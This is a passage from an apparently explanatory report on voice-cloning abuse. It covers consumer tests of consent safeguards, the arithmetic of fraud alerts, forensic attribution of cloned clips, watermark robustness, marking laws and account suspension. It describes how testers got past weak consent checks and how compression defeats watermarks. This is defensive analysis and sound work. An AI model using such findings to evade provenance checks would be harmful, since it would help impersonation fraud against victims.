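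| Descript | Recorded consent statement | The strongest check, though imperfect | Name, email or both; no charge |

The prices come from NBC Miami, which counted five products with easily bypassed safeguards. Consumer Reports counted four, leaving out Resemble AI. Resemble AI's check also failed, but IT Brew adds that the resulting clone was a poor imitation, which explains why Consumer Reports put the company in the better group.

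Consent checks and the ability to trace users did not always go together. ElevenLabs had no technical check that the speaker had consented, but it charged a fee, which would have left a payment record. Descript made unauthorised cloning harder but knew less about its users. Only Resemble AI had both some consent checks and some means of tracing users.

Consumer Reports picked the six companies for variety, so "four of six" is not an estimate for the industry. It used a private individual's voice, which a blocked-voice list would not have covered. It also tested only whether researchers could make a clone, not whether a company would have noticed if they had then used it for fraud.

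In its reply, ElevenLabs relied partly on measures of that later kind. It listed customer screening, a "voice CAPTCHA" (a test that asks the user to speak), and its no-go voices, and said it was adding signed metadata to its audio. The CAPTCHA is hard to reconcile with what the researchers found, unless ElevenLabs applied it only to some kinds of clone. Resemble AI told NBC News that it had "robust safeguards", but its result in the test does not support that claim.

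### The Speechify test

Sixteen months later, the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, worked with law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to test a single company, Speechify, and used the results in a complaint to regulators. The federation's *Draft Complaint* (2026), dated 27 July, describes how the testers opened accounts on the free and paid versions of Speechify's reading app and on Speechify Studio, its product for making voiceovers. They then cloned the voices of one private person and one public figure who had not licensed his or her voice.

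They then entered scripts from known scams. A parcel company demanded an unpaid shipping fee of $1.45, a boss who could not take calls wanted five $100 gift cards, a tax official threatened criminal charges, and a frightened grandchild needed $5,000 for bail. Speechify's stock and cloned voices read all of the scripts, and the testers saw no flag, warning or restriction. In Studio, they also cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat the New Hampshire robocall message.

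The federation found failures in nearly every safeguard it examined.

- **Identity.** Both products required only an email address to open an account.
- **Consent.** Users ticked a box and typed a name, and Speechify did not verify either.
- **Live script reading.** Studio asked the speaker to read a set text, but the check did not confirm what it appeared to confirm.
- **Public figures.** Users had to affirm that they were not submitting the voice of a celebrity or politician, but nothing stopped the Biden clone.
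- **Harmful scripts.** The testers found no working filter.
- **Paid access.** Speechify limited cloning to paying Studio customers, but that limit did not extend to every use of a finished clone.

The Biden result is the most telling because the testers used the same voice and words as the robocall, which by July 2026 was perhaps the world's best-known misuse of a cloned voice. A working check on public figures or election scripts would very likely have caught it.

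Some of the federation's conclusions go further than its evidence. It infers that Speechify may have no moderation at all, based on the test and on the company's statements that employees do not monitor user content and that it does not systematically review that content. The statements strongly support this inference, but a tester can see only whether the tool refuses a request, not whether it silently alerts staff. The federation also argues that email-only accounts leave no trail to a real person. That is true of stock voices on a free account, but Studio's cheapest plan with cloning cost $19 a month, so Speechify probably had a payment record for anyone who made a clone there. The complaint does not give the number of attempts or compare Speechify with its competitors. Its purpose was to persuade regulators to act, and its legal claims are a separate question from whether the safeguards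 worked.

According to the federation, Speechify had not answered Consumer Reports' questions in the earlier test. After the complaint, on 13 August 2026, Speechify announced the end of self-declared consent in its programming interface, and on 23 September it switched off the old method for every customer. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes the replacement, in which the speaker records a single-use phrase issued by the company. Speechify then transcribes the recording to check the words and compares the speaker with the voice sample. It normally gives customers 12 months to adapt to such a change, but it allowed much less time here because, it wrote, cloning without checking for agreement is "a safety liability". Speechify did not mention the complaint, so the timing suggests a connection but does not prove one.

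Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* adds that the company keeps the recording and the speaker's full name as evidence. This is much better proof than a ticked box, but it shows only that the speaker agreed to the clone, not to anything the clone later says. Clones that customers made under the old rules also still work, and the published changes concern the interface that other companies build on, whereas the federation tested the app and Studio.

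Other changes deal with the reseller problem. A business can now attach a code for each of its own users to a request, which Speechify calls a "safety identifier". Speechify can then limit or block that one person without cutting off the whole business. The code is optional, so a careless reseller can leave it out, and Speechify can't tell who the person is unless the reseller can match the code to a user. Speechify also refuses cloning requests from some jurisdictions, but when a request comes from a reseller's server, Speechify sees the server's location, not the user's. According to its notes on a new streaming feature, Speechify moderates each segment of text, which suggests that the interface had some form of script check by October 2026.

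### Why most alerts are false

Script checks would have caught the federation's examples, which anyone would recognise as scams. Checking everything a large service produces is harder because nearly all of it is innocent. No provider has published what share of its clips is fraudulent, so the following figures are only illustrative.

Suppose a service makes 10 million clips a day and 1 in 100,000 is fraudulent, so 100 clips are fraudulent and 9,999,900 are innocent. Suppose also that its detector catches 95 percent of the fraudulent clips and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the innocent ones.

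- True alerts: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alerts: 9,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000
- Share of alerts that are true: 95 ÷ 50,095 ≈ 0.2 percent

The detector flags about 526 innocent clips for every fraudulent one, even though it sounds accurate. If a person spent two minutes on each alert, the company would need more than 200 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day. For half the alerts to be correct without any other check, the detector would have to flag only about one in 100,000 innocent clips.

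A second check can examine only the clips that the first one flagged. If it catches 90 percent of the fraud among them and wrongly keeps 2 percent of the innocent clips, about 86 fraudulent clips and 1,000 innocent ones remain, so 8 percent of the alerts are correct. Reviewers then have 98 percent fewer clips to examine, but the company misses 14 frauds a day instead of 5.

Looking at accounts instead of single clips can help even more. Suppose that every account makes ten clips a day, and that the 100 fraudulent clips come from ten accounts. The company uses only the original detector but acts on an account only after three of its ten clips have been flagged. All ten fraudulent accounts will almost certainly reach that threshold. The chance that an innocent account reaches it is roughly 120 × 0.005³, or about 15 in a million, so about 15 of the roughly one million innocent accounts would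 also be flagged.

| Method | Fraud found | Innocent alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 of 100 clips | About 50,000 clips | 0.2% |
| Second check on flagged clips | About 86 of 100 clips | About 1,000 clips | 8% |
| Three flagged clips per account | 10 of 10 accounts | About 15 accounts | 40% |
| The same, with 100 innocent accounts that often resemble fraud | 10 of 10 accounts | About 115 accounts | 8% |

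The last row shows why the 40 percent is too optimistic. The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but a crime writer or a company that makes fraud-training videos will set off the detector repeatedly. If only 1 innocent account in 10,000 is like this, the share of true alerts falls back to 8 percent. The second check also helps much less if it responds to the same words as the first, so a developer gains more by combining different kinds of evidence, such as the script, the match with a protected voice and the payment history.

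Counting alerts per account also works better against scam operations than against political fakes, because a scammer may need a new clip for every target, while the person behind the New Hampshire calls needed only one recording. A service has to catch a single clip like that at the first attempt. Narrow rules are the best hope of doing so, because a request that combines a protected politician's voice with instructions about voting is far more likely to be harmful than the average request.

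The company's response should depend on how reliable the alert is. If only 0.2 percent of flagged accounts belong to fraudsters, suspending accounts automatically would punish hundreds of innocent customers for each fraudster. Asking users to record a new consent phrase would burden them much less and might be acceptable at that level of reliability.

### Deciding what to handle first

Alerts and outside reports end up in one queue, and a company that handles them in order of arrival will reach some too late. It should rank them first by severity, putting a threat of violence, a large payment or false voting instructions to thousands of people ahead of an embarrassing joke. It should then consider whether the harm is continuing, since suspending an account helps most while its owner is still making calls. Timing can then move a case up or down, because a bank may be able to stop a transfer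 today but not tomorrow, and a false polling date does more damage three days before a vote than three months before.

A report's credibility should affect what the company does more than how quickly it investigates. The company should immediately trust a bank's fraud team that supplies a recording and the time of the call. An anonymous complaint about a political opponent's video needs checking, because false reports are an easy way to silence someone. The company can preserve the records at once in either case, since doing so harms nobody if the report is wrong.

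A live bank-transfer fraud may last less than an hour. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) describes how Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, answered a tearful call about a car accident and an arrest from someone posing as his son. He was about to wire money to the supposed son's attorney when his real son called. Businesses face the same pressure and can lose far more. In letters the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published, Hassan cites a Hong Kong bank manager who authorised $35 million in transfers in 2020 after a cloned voice impersonated a client.

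In such a case, the bank can do more than the developer, so the developer should first make sure the bank knows. There may be no recording to analyse. If the records point to an account, one trained employee should be able to suspend it for a few hours without waiting for a committee. Even if the suspension comes too late for the person who reported the call, it may protect the next target. Hassan's letters also describe dozens of scam calls in Merrimack County, New Hampshire, in 2024, in which the callers allegedly used AI to pose as relatives or police officers. At least two residents were deceived, and one paid $5,000.

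When a political clip goes viral, everyone can hear the evidence, but suspending the user's account will not remove the copies that have already spread. The company urgently needs to find out whether its model made the clip and give platforms and election officials an answer they can rely on. A mistake is also harder to undo. The company might suppress satire, or help a politician dismiss a genuine recording as fake. When Elon Musk shared an advert with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice in July 2024, people argued over whether it was obvious parody or dangerous deception. Deciding a case like that should involve a second person with authority over policy, and preferably nobody responsible for the customer's contract.

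Both kinds of case can begin at night or on a weekend, as the New Hampshire calls did when they went out on a Sunday. A provider needs someone on duty who can search and preserve records and suspend an account, with a lawyer and a senior decision-maker on call. Banks, phone carriers, large platforms, election offices and the police need a direct contact at the company before an incident, because a general web form won't help a fraud officer who is trying to stop a payment. In the final days of an election campaign, the company should also have someone available who speaks the language and knows the candidates. If both kinds of case arrive at once, the $5,000 bail payment may need attention before a clip with a million views, because a few minutes can save the money but will barely change how many people see the clip.

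## Establishing whether a clip came from a given model

A company that receives a suspect clip may need to know whether it is synthetic, whose model made it, which account made it, and whose voice it copies. Evidence that settles one of these questions often has no bearing on the others, and a company that confuses them can blame the wrong customer.

People can't reliably tell by ear whether speech is synthetic. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to listen to 20 clips and mark every passage that sounded fabricated. The synthetic speech came from five open models and ElevenLabs, and the researchers added background noise to imitate everyday listening. On clips that were synthetic throughout, the listeners did worse than chance.

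Software that identifies whose voice a user copied also makes serious errors. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, built voice profiles of 1,168 Japanese voice actors and compared cloned speech with them. With a general-purpose model for English speech, the software wrongly matched roughly half of the clones of people outside the group to one of the actors. At the same setting, it missed 32 percent of the clones that one tool had made of the actors. A model specialised in Japanese voice acting cut the false matches to between 1.5 and 10 percent. Voice actors are a hard case because they perform in many styles, and ordinary speakers are probably easier to tell apart. Still, a clip that resembles one person's voice may be a clone of someone else's, and the resemblance does not show which company's product made it.

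Developers are mostly concerned with attribution (whose model made the clip) and account tracing (whose account did).

### Checks against the provider's own output

The quickest check is to run the clip through a classifier that the company has trained on its own model's output, human speech and the output of other systems. The classifier estimates the probability that the company's model produced the clip. ElevenLabs offers one to the public. A company can train its classifier on every model it releases, including versions that outsiders have barely seen. But the classifier relies on traces that the model leaves by accident. A new version of the model may leave different traces, and compressing the clip may erase them.

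A watermark is a trace that the company hides in the audio. Some watermarks can only be present or absent, while others carry a string of ones and zeros, or bits, that could identify the account if it is long enough. Sixteen bits have 65,536 possible values, so a service with a million customers could not give each customer a different one. It would need at least 20 bits, plus more for error checking. Without the extra bits, nearly every value would belong to a customer, and a single misread bit could identify an innocent customer.

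Provenance metadata is a signed record attached to the file. Under C2PA, the standard that ElevenLabs uses, software computes a short code from the file's contents, stores it with details of how the file was made, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can verify the signature. The code matches only that file, so the check fails if someone moves the record to another clip. A valid signature from the company is very strong evidence that the clip came from its tools, but the record is easily lost. Many apps drop it when they save a new copy, and a phone call transmits only the sound.

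The company can also search its own records, which may show both whether its model made the clip and which account requested it. An employee transcribes the clip and looks for the same words in scripts that users submitted around the time it appeared. If the company kept the audio it generated, the employee can also compare the length of each word and pause. Most current speech systems vary their delivery from one request to the next, so a close match in timing points to one request, even if several people typed the same script. Words and pauses also survive a bad phone line much better than faint acoustic traces do.

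This search fails if the company has deleted the records or never had them, and it may lead only to a reseller. Even a perfect match identifies only an account, which someone else may have used with a stolen login.

| Method | What a match supports | Effect of a phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's classifier | Attribution, as a probability | Weakens it, sometimes severely |
| Watermark | Attribution, and account tracing if the whole message survives | Depends on the design |
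| Provenance metadata | Attribution, with near certainty if the signature is valid | Destroys it |
| Search of stored scripts and audio | Attribution and account tracing | Usually small |
| Outside comparison of speech systems | Attribution to a group of similar systems | Weakens it, sometimes severely |

### How Pindrop analysed the robocall

Outsiders have no access to a company's records, so they compare the clip with samples from many speech systems. Pindrop did this with the Biden robocall, and its chief executive describes the steps in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024).

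1. Pindrop took a 39-second recording and filtered out silence, noise and music.
2. It reduced the audio to 8,000 samples a second, which keeps only frequencies below 4,000 Hz. This imitates a phone line and stops the software from relying on high frequencies that a listener would not have received.
3. It divided the audio into 155 segments of a quarter of a second each.
4. A neural network scored each segment from 0 (synthetic) to 1 (authentic). After the first two seconds, the scores fell below Pindrop's threshold of 0.3 and stayed there.
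5. The network also reduced the audio to a "fakeprint", a list of numbers that represents the traces of synthesis. Pindrop compared this with 122 text-to-speech systems.

Pindrop reported a 99 percent likelihood that the clip came from ElevenLabs "or a TTS system using similar components". It then ran the clip through ElevenLabs' public classifier, which put the likelihood at 84 percent. The traces of synthesis were strongest in words with hissing consonants, such as "preference", and in phrases Biden had probably never spoken, such as the instructions for opting out of future calls. They were weak in "What a bunch of malarkey", one of Biden's favourite expressions.

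The 99 percent does not mean that 99 in 100 of the clips Pindrop attributes to ElevenLabs came from there. Supporting that claim would require Pindrop's error rates on phone recordings of known origin, including recordings from systems outside its 122, but Balasubramaniyan gives no such rates. The words "similar components" also extend Pindrop's attribution to systems that other companies may run, but Balasubramaniyan drops this qualification by the end of the article, writing that "the attackers used ElevenLabs this time".

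The second test adds less support than it seems to because, although a different company built the classifier, both tools relied on acoustic traces in the same poor recording and could have made the same mistake. The reported suspension of an ElevenLabs account is stronger evidence, because ElevenLabs could check records that Pindrop could not see. Pindrop was probably right, but its percentages alone did not establish that.

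### Tracing clips to unfamiliar systems

Several more recent experiments have measured accuracy using MLAAD, a large and growing collection of synthetic speech in many languages. In *Anchoring the Unknown*, Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues (2026) trained software on 120 of its text-to-speech systems, and it identified the right one for 98.23 percent of new clips. When they merged closely related versions into 110 groups, accuracy rose to 99.76 percent. In *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks*, Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro (2026) used English clips and found a much wider gap between accuracy in identifying the exact system (88 percent) and the family of systems (99.65 percent).

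A developer that only wants to recognise its own output may not care which version of its model made a clip. But when several companies build on the same published model, knowing the model family isn't enough to tell which company's tool made the clip.

All these figures apply only when the true source is among the systems the software can identify. Otherwise, the correct answer is "unknown". When Negroni and colleagues tested clips from 11 unfamiliar families of systems, their software gave that answer for only 69 percent of them on average. The rate was 94 percent for MiniCPM-o-2.6 but 2.4 percent for Veena. The closest match for 99.7 percent of Veena's clips was a version of Orpheus, which uses the same underlying language model. An investigator who tested hundreds of Veena clips could therefore get the same wrong answer nearly every time and mistake that consistency for proof.

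Attribution software can also match a clip to a real company that didn't make it. For 27 percent of the clips from Qwen2.5-Omni, the closest match was Resemble AI, one of the six companies that Consumer Reports tested. The software would have rejected most Qwen clips as unknown, but an analyst who looked only at the closest match would have wrongly attributed that 27 percent to Resemble AI. *HISPASpoof* (2025) reports similar confusion in Spanish, where software trained without clips from XTTS-v1 or Fish-Speech attributed many of the clips from these unfamiliar models to XTTS-v2.

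Neamtu and colleagues did better at recognising unfamiliar systems. The false positive rate they report, 2.04 percent, is the share of clips from known systems that their software wrongly labelled unknown, not the share it attributed to the wrong system. They set the threshold to catch 95 percent of unfamiliar clips in a calibration set, so around 5 percent of such clips would be attributed to a known system that didn't produce them.

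Accuracy can also fall when the language changes. Negroni and colleagues trained their software only on English, and its accuracy averaged about 60 percent across 38 other languages. Much of the loss came from four families of voice systems whose English training clips all used one speaker's voice, and accuracy was 89 percent without them. The software had apparently learned to recognise the speaker as well as the system. This could mislead an impersonation investigation, because a famous voice might push the result towards whichever system supplied the most training clips of that person.

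*Source verification*, as described in *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025), uses software to compare a clip with a set of reference clips and estimate whether they share a source. It does not require a complete list of systems. The method suits developers because they can generate as many reference clips as they like, using the same words and voice as the suspect clip.

### What compression does to the evidence

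Most of these tests used clean audio files. A phone call may remove much of the evidence, because an ordinary phone line carries little sound above about 3,400 Hz, and Negroni and colleagues found that the most useful traces were centred above 3,000 Hz for 38 of their 44 families.

In *Clean Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Provenance Robustness*, Shi (2026) trained classifiers using three existing speech models and tested them on ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of synthetic speech, before and after compression. The table gives the points lost after compression on a 100-point accuracy score that counts both missed and wrong matches. Before compression, the classifiers scored 98, 97 and 86.

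| Treatment of the audio | WavLM | W2V2-BERT | ECAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, a common internet-call format, at 32 kbit/s | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| Opus at 12 kbit/s | 12.7 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Opus at 6 kbit/s | 43.6 | 61.0 | 76.0 |
| MP3 at 8 kbit/s | 53.5 | 53.4 | 61.5 |
| Frequencies above 4,000 Hz removed | 2.3 | 19.3 | 76.7 |
| 8-bit coding of the kind landlines use | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Moderate background noise | 27.2 | 44.6 | 66.6 |

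Light compression had almost no effect, but heavy compression severely degraded the results. Removing the high frequencies barely affected one classifier but ruined another's results, so an analyst can't assume that a tool works on phone calls because a similar one does. WavLM lost up to 70 points on a second dataset, where the task was to identify the audio codec behind each clip. Shi also tested a smaller version of Neamtu and colleagues' method, which lost up to 63 points on ASVspoof.

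The numbers are less certain than the pattern. In each test, the classifier chose among only three to five systems, and the clips shared so many speakers and scripts that Shi counts just 45 independent groups in the first dataset. Shi gives no margins of error for the phone-like treatments and applied each one separately, whereas a real call combines them. Training on compressed audio might recover some of the loss, but Shi did not test that.

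### Whether watermarks survive

Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested nine published watermarks on three datasets of speech and music. None withstood all the distortions tested, which included compression, noise and re-recording. Re-recording is a realistic problem because a victim may save a voicemail by holding one phone up to another.

Newer designs do better against particular kinds of damage. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* (2026) describes a watermark with a special setting for telephone sound. This setting uses a frequency band that contains 94.4 percent of the energy in a phone recording, compared with only 4.5 percent for the standard setting. With the telephone setting, the detector verified all 72 test recordings under each of eight distortions, though sound quality fell slightly. With only 72 recordings, the true failure rate for any one distortion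 could be as high as 4 percent. The recordings were also phone-quality before the researchers marked them. A voice company usually produces high-quality audio without knowing whether the user will play it over a phone, so it would have to use the telephone setting all the time or add both marks.

Compression can leave a watermark detectable but unreadable. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) tests a watermark called DeltaMark against neural codecs, which reduce speech to a compact code and then regenerate the sound. At 6 kbit/s, the detector found the mark in 92.5 percent of clips but recovered the full message in only 37 percent. At 3 kbit/s, the figures were 54.6 and 4.1 percent. A provider might then be able to show that its model made a clip but not which customer was responsible.

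Repeating the watermark's message can make it easier to detect after compression. *CRAW* (2026) tested another watermark on 200 clips and found that writing the message three times raised the detection score, where 1 is perfect, from 0.93 to 0.98 after one form of neural compression and from 0.68 to 0.84 after a harsher form. Three error-correcting codes more elaborate than repetition made the results worse after both forms.

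Another approach is to mark genuine speech instead. Hao, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ultrasound Watermark*, built a phone app that bounces inaudible sound off the caller's moving mouth and uses the reflections to mark the caller's speech as live. They tested it with 22 speakers on eight phone models. It could help a finance employee confirm that the boss is really speaking, provided both use the app. However, it doesn't identify which model produced a fake, and an unmarked call may come from someone without the app.

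These error rates are all for audio and do not carry over to video. A video's voice and face also need separate attribution, because a user can combine one company's synthetic voice with another company's synthetic face. Providers' own checks can likewise cover both image and sound. When OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video model in 2025, it said its internal image and audio search tools could trace a video back to Sora with high accuracy.

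### What marking laws require

Some laws now require developers to put this kind of evidence into their output. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format. The EU changed the timetable in an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that date and older ones had until 2 December, so the duty now applies to both (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The act's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to Article 50, so publishing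 open weights does not exempt a developer from marking.

A code of practice gives companies one way to comply. Independent experts wrote the code, which is dated 10 June 2026 (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate. According to the law firm PLMJ, detection results can carry a digital signature, with a code for the file, an identifier and a timestamp. This would let a journalist or court confirm which file someone tested and when. Under the code of practice, only specialists get the forensic tools for checking unmarked content, presumably because untrained users would trust a percentage too much.

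The act requires marking to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* argues that no existing technique meets all four requirements. The watermark tests support that view, at least on robustness.

California's AI Transparency Act is narrower but requires more information. Its duties start on 2 August 2026, under a 2025 amendment. It covers generative systems with more than one million monthly users, which excludes many small voice companies. Covered providers must offer a free public tool that checks whether their system made or altered an image, video or audio clip. They must also embed a hidden disclosure that is permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, where technically feasible. The public tool must not reveal personal information about the user, so it can help link a clip to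 a system but not trace the account that made it. A provider that learns a licensee has disabled the disclosure must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They require a label that people can hear or see, plus a hidden one in the file's metadata. A user can ask for audio without the audible label, but the provider must then set out the user's responsibilities in an agreement and keep, for at least six months, logs of who received the audio. Of the three sets of rules, only China's directly help with account tracing.

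| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act | China's labelling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | 2 August 2026, under the 2025 amendment | 1 September 2025 |
| Hidden mark | Must show that the content is AI-generated | Provider, system and version, time, and a unique identifier | Provider's name or code, and a content number |
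| Detection | Measures in the voluntary code | Free public tool from each covered provider | Platforms check files for the hidden label |

The EU's minimum requirement helps establish that a clip is synthetic but, unlike the other two, doesn't require the mark to name the company. Even a provider that fully complies might be unable to trace audio from a phone call, because the call doesn't carry metadata and a watermark may not survive it.

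### How much a match or a non-match proves

Suppose that a tool correctly matches 95 percent of the clips that company X's model made, and wrongly matches 1 percent of the clips that other models made. The value of a match then depends on how common X's clips are. If X makes 20 percent of all voice clones, 10,000 clips will produce these results:

- Correct matches: 2,000 × 0.95 = 1,900
- Wrong matches: 8,000 × 0.01 = 80
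- Share of matches that are right: 1,900 ÷ 1,980 ≈ 96 percent

If X makes only 2 percent of clones, the same tool produces 190 correct matches and 98 wrong ones, so a match is right 66 percent of the time. Nobody knows the real shares, especially for clips that criminals make. But the same score should be stronger evidence that a clip came from a market leader than from an obscure startup, which is another reason to think Pindrop was right about ElevenLabs.

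Comparing a clip with many systems also raises the chance of a false match. Suppose a tool ran a separate test for each of 122 systems, every test had a 1 percent rate of wrong matches, and the errors were independent. A clip from some other system would match at least one of the 122 with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹²², or about 71 percent. Reporting only the closest match would still give a wrong answer for that clip unless the tool could also return "none of these".

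A negative result can be informative when the tool works well. If X makes 20 percent of clones and the tool catches 95 percent of them, only about 1 percent of the clips without a match come from X. But if compression cuts the detection rate to 40 percent, a negative result lowers the probability that X made the clip only from 20 to 13 percent. Shi's results show that such a drop in the detection rate is realistic.

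| X's share of all clones | Matches that are right | Unmatched clips that X made | The same, if the tool catches only 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 1.2% | 13% |
| 2% | 66% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

A "no match" result therefore doesn't rule out the model as the source unless the analyst knows how well the detection tool works on recordings of that quality. The company may also have tested the clip against the wrong version of its model, or the user may have mixed synthetic speech with real recordings. A negative result from one company's tool doesn't prove that a recording is genuine, although someone spreading a fake will want to cite it as proof.

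### What should come before a public attribution

A company can start searching its logs after a weak match, but it needs much stronger evidence before publicly naming another company or a customer, because a correction rarely reaches everyone who saw the accusation.

The analyst should begin with the earliest available copy of the clip, such as the original voicemail file, and record where it came from. The analyst should then test the attribution tool under the same conditions by generating the same words with X's product and the most closely related models, passing all the samples through similar phone compression, and checking whether the tool can still tell them apart. The error rates from this test should be published with the result, because a score from a clean benchmark can't replace them.

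At least one other piece of evidence should come from a source that would not fail in the same way. A matching entry in the company's logs meets this standard when paired with an acoustic classifier, but a second acoustic classifier doesn't. Outside researchers usually can't see the logs, so they should ask the company to search them before publishing. If a vote is a day away, a few hours is a reasonable deadline. If the company doesn't answer, they can still publish, but they should describe the clip as consistent with the company's system or a similar one.

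When the company finds the request in its own records and the audio matches, it can state without hedging that its model made the clip. It should not publicly name the account holder on that basis, since the account may belong to a victim of identity theft. If it finds nothing, it should explain what it searched, including the dates, the model versions and whether it checked with resellers, so that others can weigh the result. For example, it can say "We found no matching request in our logs for January," but not "This did not come from us," because the search cannot establish that.

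## Suspending accounts, blocking voices and withdrawing models

Once a company has good evidence that a customer is impersonating someone, it has to decide how much of its service to switch off. It can close one account in minutes with little effect on anyone else, but the customer may open another. If it withdraws the model, it also cuts off everyone who uses the model honestly, including people who speak through a synthetic voice because they have lost their own.

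### A graded response

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts incident response from cybersecurity for developers of advanced AI models. It sorts the measures developers can take into five groups: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its features, restricting what it can be used for, and shutting it down. Developers can combine these measures and trigger them automatically or by hand. They can also keep an allowlist of approved customers who retain access when everyone else loses it.

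O'Brien and colleagues focused on catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone design a pathogen, so their thresholds do not suit a forged phone call, but their advice on preparation still applies. They want developers to decide in advance what will trigger each measure, who can order it and what customers will do if the service stops. One of their examples is Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. A voice company could similarly let any trained moderator freeze an account, but allow only senior staff to withdraw a model.

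Later work on AI in general has built on these ideas. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) made deployment corrections part of a wider security programme and stressed that they depend on continuous logging. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that companies assign responsibility for deactivating a system that misbehaves. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies what companies did after incidents, rather than what they had planned. For example, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the data protection authority's 2023 order. But *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still listed incident-response playbooks for AI among the work that organisations could take on.

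The measures for voice and video tools are listed below, from narrow to broad. Nobody has measured most of these properties, so the entries are judgements.

| Measure | Speed | Harm to innocent users | Ease of evasion | Sign that it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze one account | Minutes | Low, if the company has the right account | Easy | The same voice or script appears in new clips |
| Freeze linked accounts | Hours | Moderate, because families and colleagues share cards and networks | Harder | A new account reuses an old card, recording or script |
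| Disable a cloned voice | Minutes | Low, unless the real speaker relies on it | Easy, if users can upload the recording again | A new clone closely matches the disabled one |
| Add a person to the blocked-voice list | Hours to days | Moderate, because some people sound alike | Depends on the matching software | A tester or user still obtains a usable clone |
| Restrict a feature | Days to weeks | High | Depends on whether the restriction covers every product | The same abuse continues through another product |
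| Withdraw the model | Hours if hosted | Very high | Hard if hosted, easy with open weights | Copies or older versions still produce clips |

If one customer is responsible for an impersonation, the company should act against that customer's accounts. If several unconnected customers are imitating the same person, it should block that person's voice. If many customers are abusing a feature in different ways, suspending more accounts will not solve the problem, and the company needs to change the feature.

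### Saving the evidence before deleting anything

Freezing an account stops it from producing new audio but keeps the records that the company needs to find linked accounts, decide an appeal fairly or help the police. Deleting the account may destroy those records. *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends isolating the system, preserving logs in a form that reveals tampering, and keeping a timeline of each decision. The paper is about AI agents rather than voice tools, but this advice applies here too.

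In a live fraud, a moderator should freeze the account at once and then copy its records to storage that routine deletion does not reach. The freeze also has to block the user from deleting anything, since a guilty user who sees a suspension notice may try to delete evidence. The company should also disable any cloned voice without erasing the recording behind it. ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* lists "removal of voices" among the company's penalties but does not explain whether the company keeps the underlying sample.

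Police may sometimes ask a company to delay suspending an account. O'Brien and colleagues note that security teams occasionally leave an intruder undisturbed to learn the person's identity and aims. In an impersonation case, detectives might want a few hours to identify accomplices before a suspension alerts them. But the suspect would still have access to the tool during that time and may call another victim.

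If police ask a company to delay suspending an account, the company should agree only if the request is specific and has an end time, and only if it can watch the account and stop a new attack. It should first call the police force back on a number it already has, because scammers impersonate police officers too. The request is not a court order, and the company can refuse it. There is rarely a good reason to wait when the clip is political and voters are already hearing it.

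### Freezing one account and finding the others

The effect of a ban depends heavily on timing, as a case at Synthesia shows. In January 2023, videos appeared in which Synthesia's avatars posed as foreign supporters of Burkina Faso's military junta. Synthesia told Vice that it had banned the user but would not name them (*Someone Made AI Videos of ‘Americans’ Backing a Military Coup*, 2023). Chief executive Victor Riparbelli said that the scripts contained no explicit language and that a moderator needed "deep contextual understanding" to recognise the problem.

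Synthesia suspended the account behind Wolf News, a fictional outlet, after someone alerted the company to the videos. *Disinformation groups used AI to spread propaganda* reports that Synthesia then had four people monitoring violations, and that two Wolf News clips each drew no more than several hundred views. The suspension probably came before the clips did much harm.

A third campaign, in which avatars named Noah and Emma presented fake news reports favourable to Venezuela's government, had a much larger audience. Synthesia said it banned the client as soon as an employee found the video on Twitter, according to The Irish Times' *Deep fake news videos ramp up misinformation in Venezuela* (2023). By then, the channel's videos had received hundreds of thousands of views on YouTube, and state broadcasters had aired them.

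Synthesia's review did not stop the videos before publication in any of these cases. *Disinformation groups used AI to spread propaganda* notes that Synthesia's terms already prohibited political use of the avatars, so the company had the right rule but failed to detect the violations. Three campaigns in about three months were also a sign that banning customers one at a time was not enough.

The next measure is to look for other accounts controlled by the same people. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes how the company banned a set of accounts linked to a Russian influence operation that it had exposed a year earlier. The operators had evaded the earlier action by returning to OpenAI and by trying other companies' tools to make videos for YouTube.

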